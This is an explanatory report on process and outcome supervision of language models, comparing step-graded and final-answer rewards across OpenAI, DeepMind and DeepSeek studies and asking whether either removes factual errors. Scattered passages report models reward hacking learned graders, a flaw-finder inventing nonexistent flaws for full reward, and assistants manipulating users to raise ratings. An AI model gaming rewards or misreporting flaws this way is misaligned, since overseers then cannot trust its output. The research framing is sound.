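# Process supervision of language models and whether it can eliminate factual errors

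## What process supervision grades and what counts as a factual error

Process supervision is a method of improving a language model's answers by giving feedback on each step of its written reasoning. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. Researchers compared the two on grade-school mathematics in 2022. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) brought the idea to a wider public. It reported results on harder problems and presented the method partly as a remedy for hallucinations, which are fluent false statements. Mathematics is an unusual place to test such a remedy because a reader can check nearly every line of a solution against the lines above it, which isn't possible with a birthday or a court citation.

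### Steps and chains of thought

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, based on all the text before it. Developers first train the model to predict the next word or fragment in a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which they then adjust with further training.

A model can answer a hard question immediately or write out its reasoning first, which is called its chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. A model that answered immediately chose "sugar cube" and forced its interpretation of each line to fit. A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and answered correctly. Its reasoning included the false claim that burning grinds a candle down, but this error didn't make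 the answer wrong.

A chain of thought is running text, so somebody has to decide where each step ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes splitting the text at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit tags. Steps are therefore divided for convenience, usually into lines or sentences, and a single step can contain several claims, some true and some false.

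### Reward models and their two uses

Grading by hand is slow, so developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to score the language model's output. To train an outcome-supervised reward model, developers collect many solutions to each problem, mark each one right or wrong (usually by automatically checking the final answer), and train the reward model to predict that mark. A process-supervised reward model learns from marks on individual steps. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, for instance technically valid but subtly misleading.

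The researchers used these labels only up to the first mistake in a solution. Both kinds of supervision therefore give the same information about a fully correct solution, namely that every step is right. For a wrong solution, both show that a mistake exists, but only step labels show where it is.

At test time the process-supervised reward model assigns each step a probability of being correct, and the score of the whole solution is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Five steps at 0.95 each give about 0.77. If one of them falls to 0.2, the product drops to about 0.16, so a single doubtful step can sharply lower the score of the whole solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes other step graders, including human annotators, language models that write a critique before they give a score, and formal proof tools that label steps automatically.

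Developers use reward models in two ways. One is best-of-N sampling, in which they sample N answers to the same question and keep the one with the highest score. This changes which answer the user sees but, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses, does not change the underlying model. If all N answers contain the same invented fact, the selected answer will contain it too.

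The other use is reinforcement learning, which changes the model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With process supervision, each step can earn its own reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets that reward at the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. The sum of these rewards over a solution is the logarithm of the product above, so with this reward, selection and training favour the same answers. The textbook also warns that if the reward model favours steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

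In their 2023 study, Lightman and colleagues tested only best-of-N selection and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Their results concern picking a good solution out of many, and provide little direct evidence about how a model would behave after training on step rewards.

### One answer under three checks

Suppose a user supplies a short passage about an imaginary library. It opened in 1911 with 4,000 books, all of which the town council had bought; it gained 150 books a year; and it closed in 1931. The user asks how many books it held at the end. The right answer is 4,000 plus 20 times 150, or 7,000. A model replies in five steps:

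1. The library opened with 4,000 books, which local families had donated.
2. It was open from 1911 to 1931, which is 20 years.
3. Its first librarian took up her post on 3 May 1911.
4. At 150 books a year, 20 years adds 3,500 books.
5. So the library held 4,000 + 3,500 = 7,500 books when it closed.

Step 1 contradicts the passage. The date in step 3 is made up, because the passage never mentions a librarian. Suppose the town's records show that she started in 1913. Step 4 contains an arithmetic error, and step 5 uses the incorrect result.

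| Error | Final-answer check | Logic check | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated books (step 1) | Missed | Caught only if the passage counts as a premise | Caught, against the passage |
| Invented date (step 3) | Missed | Missed | Caught, if a record of the true date exists |
| Arithmetic slip (step 4) | Shows up as a wrong total, with no location | Caught | Missed, unless some source gives the total |

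If the slip is corrected, the total becomes 7,000 and a final-answer check gives full marks, even though the other two false statements remain. This is a trace error, meaning at least one wrong step in an answer whose final result is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines a sample of 237 reasoning traces and finds trace errors in 24. Only two of those lacked a valid argument for their correct answer. Of the rest, eight had errors that were in exploratory passages or that the model later repaired, seven had errors in supplementary claims, and seven had numerical or algebraic slips that did not change the requested conclusion. This is reassuring for users who want only the answer, but those who read the working and repeat it elsewhere have more to worry about. The errors in supplementary claims are the most similar to the librarian's date.

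The errors a step grader catches depend on which kinds it is told to look for. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) sorts errors in mathematical steps into logical inconsistencies, calculation errors and errors carried over from an earlier step. In that scheme, step 4 is a calculation error and step 5 a carried-over one, while the librarian's date could at most count as an unsupported assumption. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, has categories closer to the other two mistakes: a contradiction of an explicit statement in the text, and a claim that the text does not support. But an unsupported claim can be true. If the model had given the librarian's true starting date, a grader with only the passage could have objected on the same grounds.

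A logical error is a step that does not follow from earlier steps. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whether or not the reasoning around it is valid. Step 5 contains both, because bad arithmetic produces a false claim about how many books a library held. Better step grading can therefore remove some factual errors by removing the bad reasoning that leads to them. The invented date has no visible bad reasoning behind it, so only a grader with access to the correct date can tell that it is wrong.

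### What "hallucination" has meant

Much of the confusion over process supervision comes from the word "hallucination". In its May 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that advanced models still produce "logical mistakes, often called hallucinations". In the accompanying paper, Lightman and colleagues first tie the word to "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty", but then explain that hallucinations matter because one logical error can derail a long solution. The paper treats invented facts and faulty deductions as one problem, though its experiments mainly address faulty deductions.

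By September 2025, OpenAI was using a different definition. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The research paper of the same name, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), opens with an example in which a leading open model was asked for Kalai's birthday. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. None of these replies contains a faulty inference that a logic check could find.

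Like OpenAI in its earlier usage, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts logical inconsistency as hallucination. But a reader who applies the 2025 meaning to the 2023 announcement will take fewer mistakes in mathematics as evidence of fewer invented facts, though the experiments did not measure invented facts. OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

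A more useful division separates false statements by what they contradict. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from a request to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which one model answered with 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The question contains everything needed to correct that answer, and a model that spelled the word out letter by letter correctly counted one. The birthday error is extrinsic, because the date can't be worked out from the question. In the library example, the error about the donated books is intrinsic and the error about the librarian's date is extrinsic.

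The meanings of these terms have also shifted. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* to describe machine-written summaries of news articles. They called a detail "extrinsic" if it could not be inferred from the article, even if it was true. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although its source text did not give the year. But human annotators found that over 90% of the extrinsic material in the sample was wrong.

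*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) goes further and separates hallucination from factual error. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data, whether or not it is true. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held and answers "Tokyo", it is factually wrong but has not hallucinated. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Games were held in Paris. The distinction helps diagnose why a model fails. For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, though, the Tokyo answer is false, so this report counts it as a factual error.

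### Two readings of "eliminate"

The claim that a method could eliminate factual errors is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means that the model answers what people ask and writes nothing false. Kalai and colleagues suggest a matching standard for long replies, in which any response that contains a falsehood counts as an error. The library answer would fail this standard even after its arithmetic was corrected. OpenAI regards perfect accuracy as unattainable because no model could determine the answers to some questions, however large it is or however good its search tools are.

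On the weaker reading, the model only has to avoid confident false statements, by saying "I don't know" when unsure. This is called abstention, and OpenAI cites it as the reason hallucinations are not inevitable. The company illustrates the tradeoff by comparing two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Abstention cut errors by almost two thirds, while correct answers fell by only two percentage points. But when the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

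Useful abstention requires some measure of how likely an answer is to be correct. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. A perfectly calibrated model can still make many errors. If it answers every question with 50% confidence and is right half the time, half its answers are wrong. Answering only when confidence is higher reduces the error rate, but a calibrated model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident will still be wrong up to one time in ten. Testing the weaker reading therefore requires a stated threshold.

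An evaluation of factual errors also needs to count how often the model answers, since a model that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. Step labels like those Lightman and colleagues collected in 2023 were not designed with abstention in mind. Annotators were instructed to give the positive label only to correct steps that also made progress towards a solution, so an admission of ignorance could probably have earned a neutral label at best.

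Lightman and colleagues argue that grading each step makes models more reliable because it shows where reasoning goes wrong and rewards reasoning that people endorse. Advocates of outcome supervision reply that rewarding the final answer is enough. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, supports them, arguing that such rewards take few resources to produce and avoid the subjectivity of step grades. A third position is that no grading of steps can remove every false claim, which follows if hallucination is an innate limitation of language models, as *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) contends.

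## The case for rewarding every correct step

The general argument for process supervision came before the experiments. In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, published the essay *Supervise process, not outcomes*. They placed machine-learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. In an outcome-based system, developers adjust all the parts together until the final results look good. In a process-based system, people break the task into parts they understand and supervise each one directly. The essay uses the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of the process-based approach. Its engineers had no record of near-identical telescopes to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

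Stuhlmüller and Byun give two main reasons for supervising process rather than outcomes. First, outcomes often arrive too late to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a policy forecast was right, but a person can judge today whether each part of the analysis makes sense. Second, any measure of outcomes only approximates what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to corrupt the measure than to do the work. If people judge each part on its merits, there is no final score to corrupt. Ought calls this "safety by construction". *Thoughts on process based supervision* lists other names the idea has since been given, including "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

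"Process" had a broad meaning in this essay. In one example, a literature review on whether iron supplements help, the reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one is a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. Much of this work involves opening and reading sources, so the reviewer would probably catch an invented study. In the mathematical experiments that followed, a step was a line of written reasoning, and the grader judged it from the problem and the lines above. Because this grading used no sources, its success is weak evidence for the broader procedure, and the arguments for the broader procedure do little to justify grading lines this way.

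In the essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers can almost always improve any single measure by optimising the whole system for it, and that in image recognition and language processing, systems built that way had already beaten more structured ones. They hoped that one component of a process-based system might protect it by rejecting changes that made the others harder to understand. A commenter asked why anyone under pressure to get better results would build in such a rule. The case for process supervision is much easier to make if supervising steps doesn't reduce accuracy, and experiments can measure whether it does.

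### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, reported the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the system got wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with right answers in which human raters found a mistake in the reasoning.

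The most outcome-based setup used no human-written solutions except five examples in the prompt. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number. They repeated this cycle up to five times, which is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In the most process-based setup, the model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

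The researchers also trained reward models of both kinds. For the process-supervised one, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. At test time, the system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote, which takes the most common answer, or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. Some versions also used a reward model during training. With the process-supervised model, these versions sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one, and then trained on the finished solutions.

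| Training of the language model | How it chose among 96 solutions | Trace error (rater range) | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome-supervised reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
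| Human-written solutions | Process-supervised reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on outcome-supervised scores | Outcome-supervised reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on outcome-supervised scores | Outcome-supervised reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
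| Human-written solutions, then reinforcement learning on process-supervised scores | Process-supervised reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Final-answer error was similar under both kinds of supervision: 23.5% against 22.3% with majority voting, and 16.6% against 14.8% with an outcome-supervised reward model. Someone who needs only the answer could therefore avoid paying for full solutions. Trace error, which measures mistakes in the reasoning, differed much more. It was 12.4% at best with reinforcement learning directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the version trained on step scores.

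The 12.4% figure applies only to models that had not first learned from human-written solutions. When models had, reinforcement learning on final answers also reached a trace error of 3.7%, provided that a reward model picked the solution. Much of the benefit therefore came from imitating good solutions and from careful selection. Training on step scores added little to either. Trace error stayed about the same as with selection alone. When the model wrote just one answer, with no selection, final-answer error was 34.4% after training on step scores, compared with 35.0% after training on final answers and 31.2% after training on outcome-supervised scores.

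The trace errors are easy to recognise as bad reasoning. For example, in two problems the model reaches the correct answer with an explanation that would serve a student badly. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model's solution includes "there are 2 days in a day" and arrives at 12. In the other, the working concludes that a leaking boat took on 1.6 litres of water, but the final answer is 16.

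Raters often disagreed about less obvious cases. Two people rated each of 200 solutions per system. The low end of each range in the table counts a solution as flawed only if both raters thought so, and the high end counts it if either did. The range is 2.1% to 22.8% for the 12.4% figure and 0.5% to 7.1% for the 3.8% figure, so the two overlap. Raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, which makes chance agreement likely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34. In a random sample of five supposed trace errors, the researchers considered one solution correct; a rater had objected to a blank line. The difference has the same direction throughout the table, but its size is uncertain.

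After each step, the outcome-supervised reward model predicted whether the solution would end in the right answer. Surprisingly, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer to check it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that newer models also became better at checking individual steps when training rewarded only correct verdicts on final answers. These results support proponents' view that reward models are useful because they check steps, but also suggest that developers may not always need step labels to train models to do so.

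Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. They therefore expect the two kinds of supervision to diverge more outside mathematics, and recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback otherwise. Their own experiments covered only mathematics. On pre-algebra problems from a harder collection, every system got between 60% and 70% wrong, with no visible trend by type of supervision. They also let systems decline to answer some questions, which cut final-answer error sharply.

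### OpenAI's comparison on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a stronger model, harder problems and about eighty times as many step labels. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of math problems at the level of high-school competitions. They built their large models from the GPT-4 base model. They moved most of the official test problems into the training set to have more data, and kept 500 for the test.

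People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. Knowing the answer helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but graders of open questions would not have that help.

Multiplying the step probabilities to score a solution slightly penalises length, since ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82 and forty give 0.45. But using the lowest step probability as the score instead made little difference, giving 77.6% on the test problems compared with 78.2% for the product.

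Multiplying step scores suits solutions that go straight from the problem to the answer. Many newer models write long reasoning in which they try ideas, abandon them and start again. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) finds that wrong steps in such reasoning seldom affect the final answer, so choosing solutions by step validity alone is likely to work less well. A rule that punishes every mistake would also punish those the model later corrected.

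The generator, the model that wrote the solutions, made 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The process-supervised reward model picked an attempt with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. In a July 2023 talk hosted by OpenAI, Lightman reported 72.4% for the outcome-supervised reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The team then repeated the test on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics competition exams, all newer than GPT-4's training text, with 100 attempts per question.

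| Test (number of questions) | Process-supervised | Outcome-supervised | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500) | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams together (234) | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process-supervised model scored highest on every exam. Its nine-point lead over outcome supervision looks somewhat less impressive because the outcome-supervised model was a weak baseline on the three AP exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. It did worse than a plain majority vote on all three (third column). The process-supervised model beat majority voting by between four and nine points on the AP exams and by about twenty on the AMC, the only competition mathematics exams in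 the set.

Process supervision also made the model less likely to give wrong solutions high scores. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the outcome-supervised model's choices got slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to score well. The process-supervised model's choices did not get worse in this way. It still made mistakes, such as in a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls, where it accepted a step that counted five favourable cases when there were ten.

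These large models were not a fair test of the two methods, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. The outcome-supervised model had learned from roughly ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process-supervised model had learned mostly from wrong solutions that the researchers had picked for being convincing. To separate the effects, they ran a controlled comparison on much smaller models, using the large process-supervised model in place of human labellers. Three sets of small reward models learned from identical solutions and differed only in their labels:

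- The first received a label for each step, up to the first mistake.
- The second received one label per solution, which was positive only if the large model accepted every step.
- The third received one label per solution, based only on whether the final answer was right.

Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Among the small models trained with one label per solution, those whose labels took the reasoning into account did better than those whose labels came only from the final answer. Part of the advantage of process supervision therefore comes from no longer rewarding right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and the rest comes from showing the model where the mistake is. This is the study's best evidence for the proponents' account, because only the labels varied. Lightman and colleagues add that MATH probably exaggerates the first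 part, since its short, checkable answers make it common to get the right answer by luck. They leave readers to decide which outcome-supervised model is the fairer comparison.

The researchers used the same small models to test active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to label. A preliminary reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The researchers then filled four-fifths of the training set with the highest-scoring solutions that had wrong answers, since each of these must contain a mistake that the preliminary model had missed. They estimated that one label chosen this way was as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Retraining the preliminary model along the way should have helped further, but it was unstable and brought no gain.

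All of these results are based on final answers. Lightman and colleagues did not report how often the chosen solutions contained a wrong step, so the study has no measure comparable to DeepMind's trace error. It also did not measure the accuracy of claims about people, dates or sources. The chemistry and physics exams presumably required some remembered facts, but a wrong fact affected the score only if it changed the final answer.

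### Locating the mistake

Lightman and colleagues attribute the strength of process supervision to easier credit assignment, which means working out which part of a long sequence caused its outcome. If a ten-step solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label doesn't show which of the ten steps contains the first mistake, and the reward model can narrow it down only by comparing many solutions. Step labels show that the first six steps are correct and the first mistake is at, say, step 7.

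Step labels matter most on hard problems. If the generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, nearly every attempt is labeled "wrong", and one more such label adds almost no information. Step labels still distinguish an attempt that went wrong immediately from one that was nearly right. The study includes a trigonometry problem that the generator solved in about two of 1,860 attempts (0.1%), and the process-supervised model ranked a correct solution first.

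In his talk, Lightman suggested that much more data might close the part of the gap between outcome and process supervision that false positives do not explain. On that view, outcome labels contain the necessary information, but each label provides little of it, and process supervision learns the same thing more efficiently. The case for process supervision then depends as much on how much data each method needs as on what each can achieve.

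Lightman and colleagues use the same reasoning to reconcile their findings with those of Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, who found that process and outcome supervision nearly tied on final answers. In Lightman and colleagues' small-scale data, a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision pulls ahead only as the number of step labels grows. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, which would put them at the point where the two methods perform similarly.

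That explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by collecting hundreds of thousands of step labels on GSM8K. Other differences between the studies could also have contributed. Grade-school solutions are short, so they have fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed, and the outcome-supervised reward model already agreed with most of the step labels. DeepMind's process-supervised reward model also began as a copy of the outcome-supervised one and received only light further training, so the two had little chance to diverge. The studies are therefore compatible, but the quantity of data may be only one of several reasons their results differ.

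### Reasoning that people can follow

Making an AI system safer sometimes makes it less capable, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues describe process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, because they consider it safer and it also led to more right answers. They left open whether this holds beyond mathematics. If it does, it would remove the worry in Ought's essay that competition will push developers towards supervising outcomes.

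Only the accuracy half of this claim rests on an experiment. For the safety half, Lightman and colleagues cite Stuhlmüller and Byun and argue that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning. But their comparison used reward models only to select solutions, so it could not show whether rewarding steps changes how a model reasons. OpenAI's announcement obscured this by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In his talk, Lightman called it an open question how to use the labels to train a model to write better solutions.

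Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined how rewarding only final answers affects a model's reasoning. They trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks and took two measurements before and after training. First, they cut the reasoning short at successive points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing early, the remaining text had little influence on it. Second, they removed the answer from the reasoning and asked another model to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the two guesses differed, the reasoning was not complete enough to follow without the question.

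After training on final answers, the written reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks and was harder to follow on its own in 17. In one task, on manipulating matrices, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues could fix both problems without losing accuracy by adding the two measures to the reward, or by first training on a small number of good worked solutions.

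This evidence supports the proponents' claim that rewarding final answers doesn't ensure that a reader can check the reasoning. It gives less support to their proposal to reward each correct step, because the added reward scored the reasoning as a whole. The models were also small, and many of the tasks could be solved without any written reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The harm done by rewarding lucky answers in training depends partly on how often flawed reasoning produces them. In *GRACE*, the benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. That figure is a share of the flawed traces, not of all correct answers. Sometimes the model corrected itself. In other cases it relied on something it had memorised instead of the supplied text, and this happened to match the expected answer. Rewarding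 final answers would strengthen that habit, which will produce a factual error whenever the memory is wrong.

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used step rewards to train the model that writes the reasoning, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They chose chess because a program can check much of what a player might say about a position. They taught language models to analyse candidate moves in a fixed format, with explicit claims about captures, likely continuations and each side's chance of winning. They took the correct values for these claims from a chess engine and the rules of the game. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded one version only for the right move and the required format, and the other for correct claims as well.

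Rewarding only the move raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 21.2% to 53.4%. But the average error in its stated winning chances grew from 31 to 45 percentage points, and the share of positions in which it recommended its own highest-rated move fell from 96% to 72%. Adding rewards for the claims left accuracy almost unchanged at 53.6%, but reduced the error to 22 points and raised the share to 98%. The same pattern appeared on GSM8K. Rewarding the claims made the model's reasons more reliable with little effect on accuracy, so the alignment tax here was close to zero, not negative.

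Of the studies here, Kim and colleagues' chess study comes closest to showing that step rewards can reduce false statements as well as bad deductions. The grader checked claims about the position, such as Black having an 87% chance of winning, against a chess engine. The result depends on having an engine that can evaluate any position, and Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to domains where such checking is possible.

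Crudely designed step rewards can also go wrong. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a very small model for matching the intermediate results in reference solutions. Its final-answer accuracy rose, but fewer of its reasoning traces were logically valid, though the researchers checked validity on only 45 questions.

The case for process supervision is strongest for mathematical proofs, because a proof has no final number to reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning. They trained one model to find flaws in proofs and score them 0, 0.5 or 1, then used those scores to train another model to write proofs. They also rewarded the second model for assessing its own proofs accurately, so that reporting a flaw earned a higher reward than denying it. With a lot of computation at test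 time, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

This method rewarded the quality of the reasoning and worked on problems for which checking the final answer is useless. It scored whole proofs rather than each step, so it was not strictly process supervision. The flaw-finding model also needed supervision, because its initial training rewarded it only for giving a proof the right score, and it could earn the full reward while reporting flaws that did not exist. Shao and colleagues had to train a third model to check whether the reported flaws were real. With that model's feedback, the average quality rating of the flaw-finder's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

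## The case for rewarding only the final answer

Any learned grader makes mistakes, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit them. A program that compares a final number with the known answer is much harder to exploit. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model using only such programs to check correctness, and explained why it had given up on step graders.

### What DeepSeek's final-answer training achieved

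*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started as a base model with 671 billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. Its reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. A program checked mathematics answers against the known ones and ran tests on code. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

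The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm scored each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and, ignoring the format reward, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the whole of a right answer more likely, including any bad steps in it, which is the credit-assignment problem that Lightman and colleagues hoped to solve with step labels. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

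R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% with majority voting. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without having been shown how.

The second model, R1, went through several more stages of training. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base without this kind of reasoning training.

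| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

On MATH-500, Lightman and colleagues' test set, R1-Zero scored much higher with one attempt per problem than their process-supervised reward model did by choosing among many attempts (78.2%). Most of that difference probably comes from two years of progress in language models, since DeepSeek-V3 already scored 90.2%. The AIME result is better evidence for final-answer rewards because DeepSeek-V3 had much more room to improve there.

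R1-Zero was poor at following instructions, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, Guo and colleagues trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language, though the language reward slightly reduced its performance. For general requests, they used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model scored the reasoning as well as the reply. R1-Zero is therefore the purer test of final-answer rewards, because R1 needed these other kinds of training to become a usable product.

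The method also depended on the starting model. When the team tried it on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, accuracy on the AIME did not meaningfully improve, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Final-answer rewards can only reinforce good solutions that a model already sometimes produces.

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step graders

Guo and colleagues list process-supervised reward models among their unsuccessful attempts and give three reasons:

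- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as a step.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people cannot label steps on the necessary scale.
- A learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the grader to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the training.

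A step is harder to define in the reasoning of models like R1-Zero than in the short solutions of 2023, because R1-Zero's reasoning could run to thousands of words and return to earlier points.

The objection about reward hacking applies to more than step graders. For reasoning tasks, the R1 team avoided all learned reward models, "whether outcome-based or process-based". It had encountered reward hacking with a model that judged the helpfulness of R1's final replies. Longer training against preference-based rewards made the problem appear, so the team used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. This is a good reason to prefer fixed rules to learned judges, but not a reason to reject a step grader that applies fixed rules, such as the chess engine that Kim and colleagues used to check claims about a position.

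Guo and colleagues also concede that step graders are good at choosing among finished answers, which is the use that Lightman and colleagues tested. But they report that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefit was small compared with the extra computation. They give no figures for this comparison, and they caution that their failures do not prove the approach unworkable. R1-Zero shows that a strong model can learn to reason very well without step grades. The experiment did not test whether a good step grader would have helped the model learn faster or make fewer false statements along the way.

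### A theorem about how much data each method needs

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes does not take far more data than learning from individual steps. Some researchers had assumed that it must, because a single mark has to account for a long series of decisions. The proof concerns a fixed collection of solutions, each with H steps, and every step has a true reward. The learner sees all these rewards under process supervision but only their total under outcome supervision.

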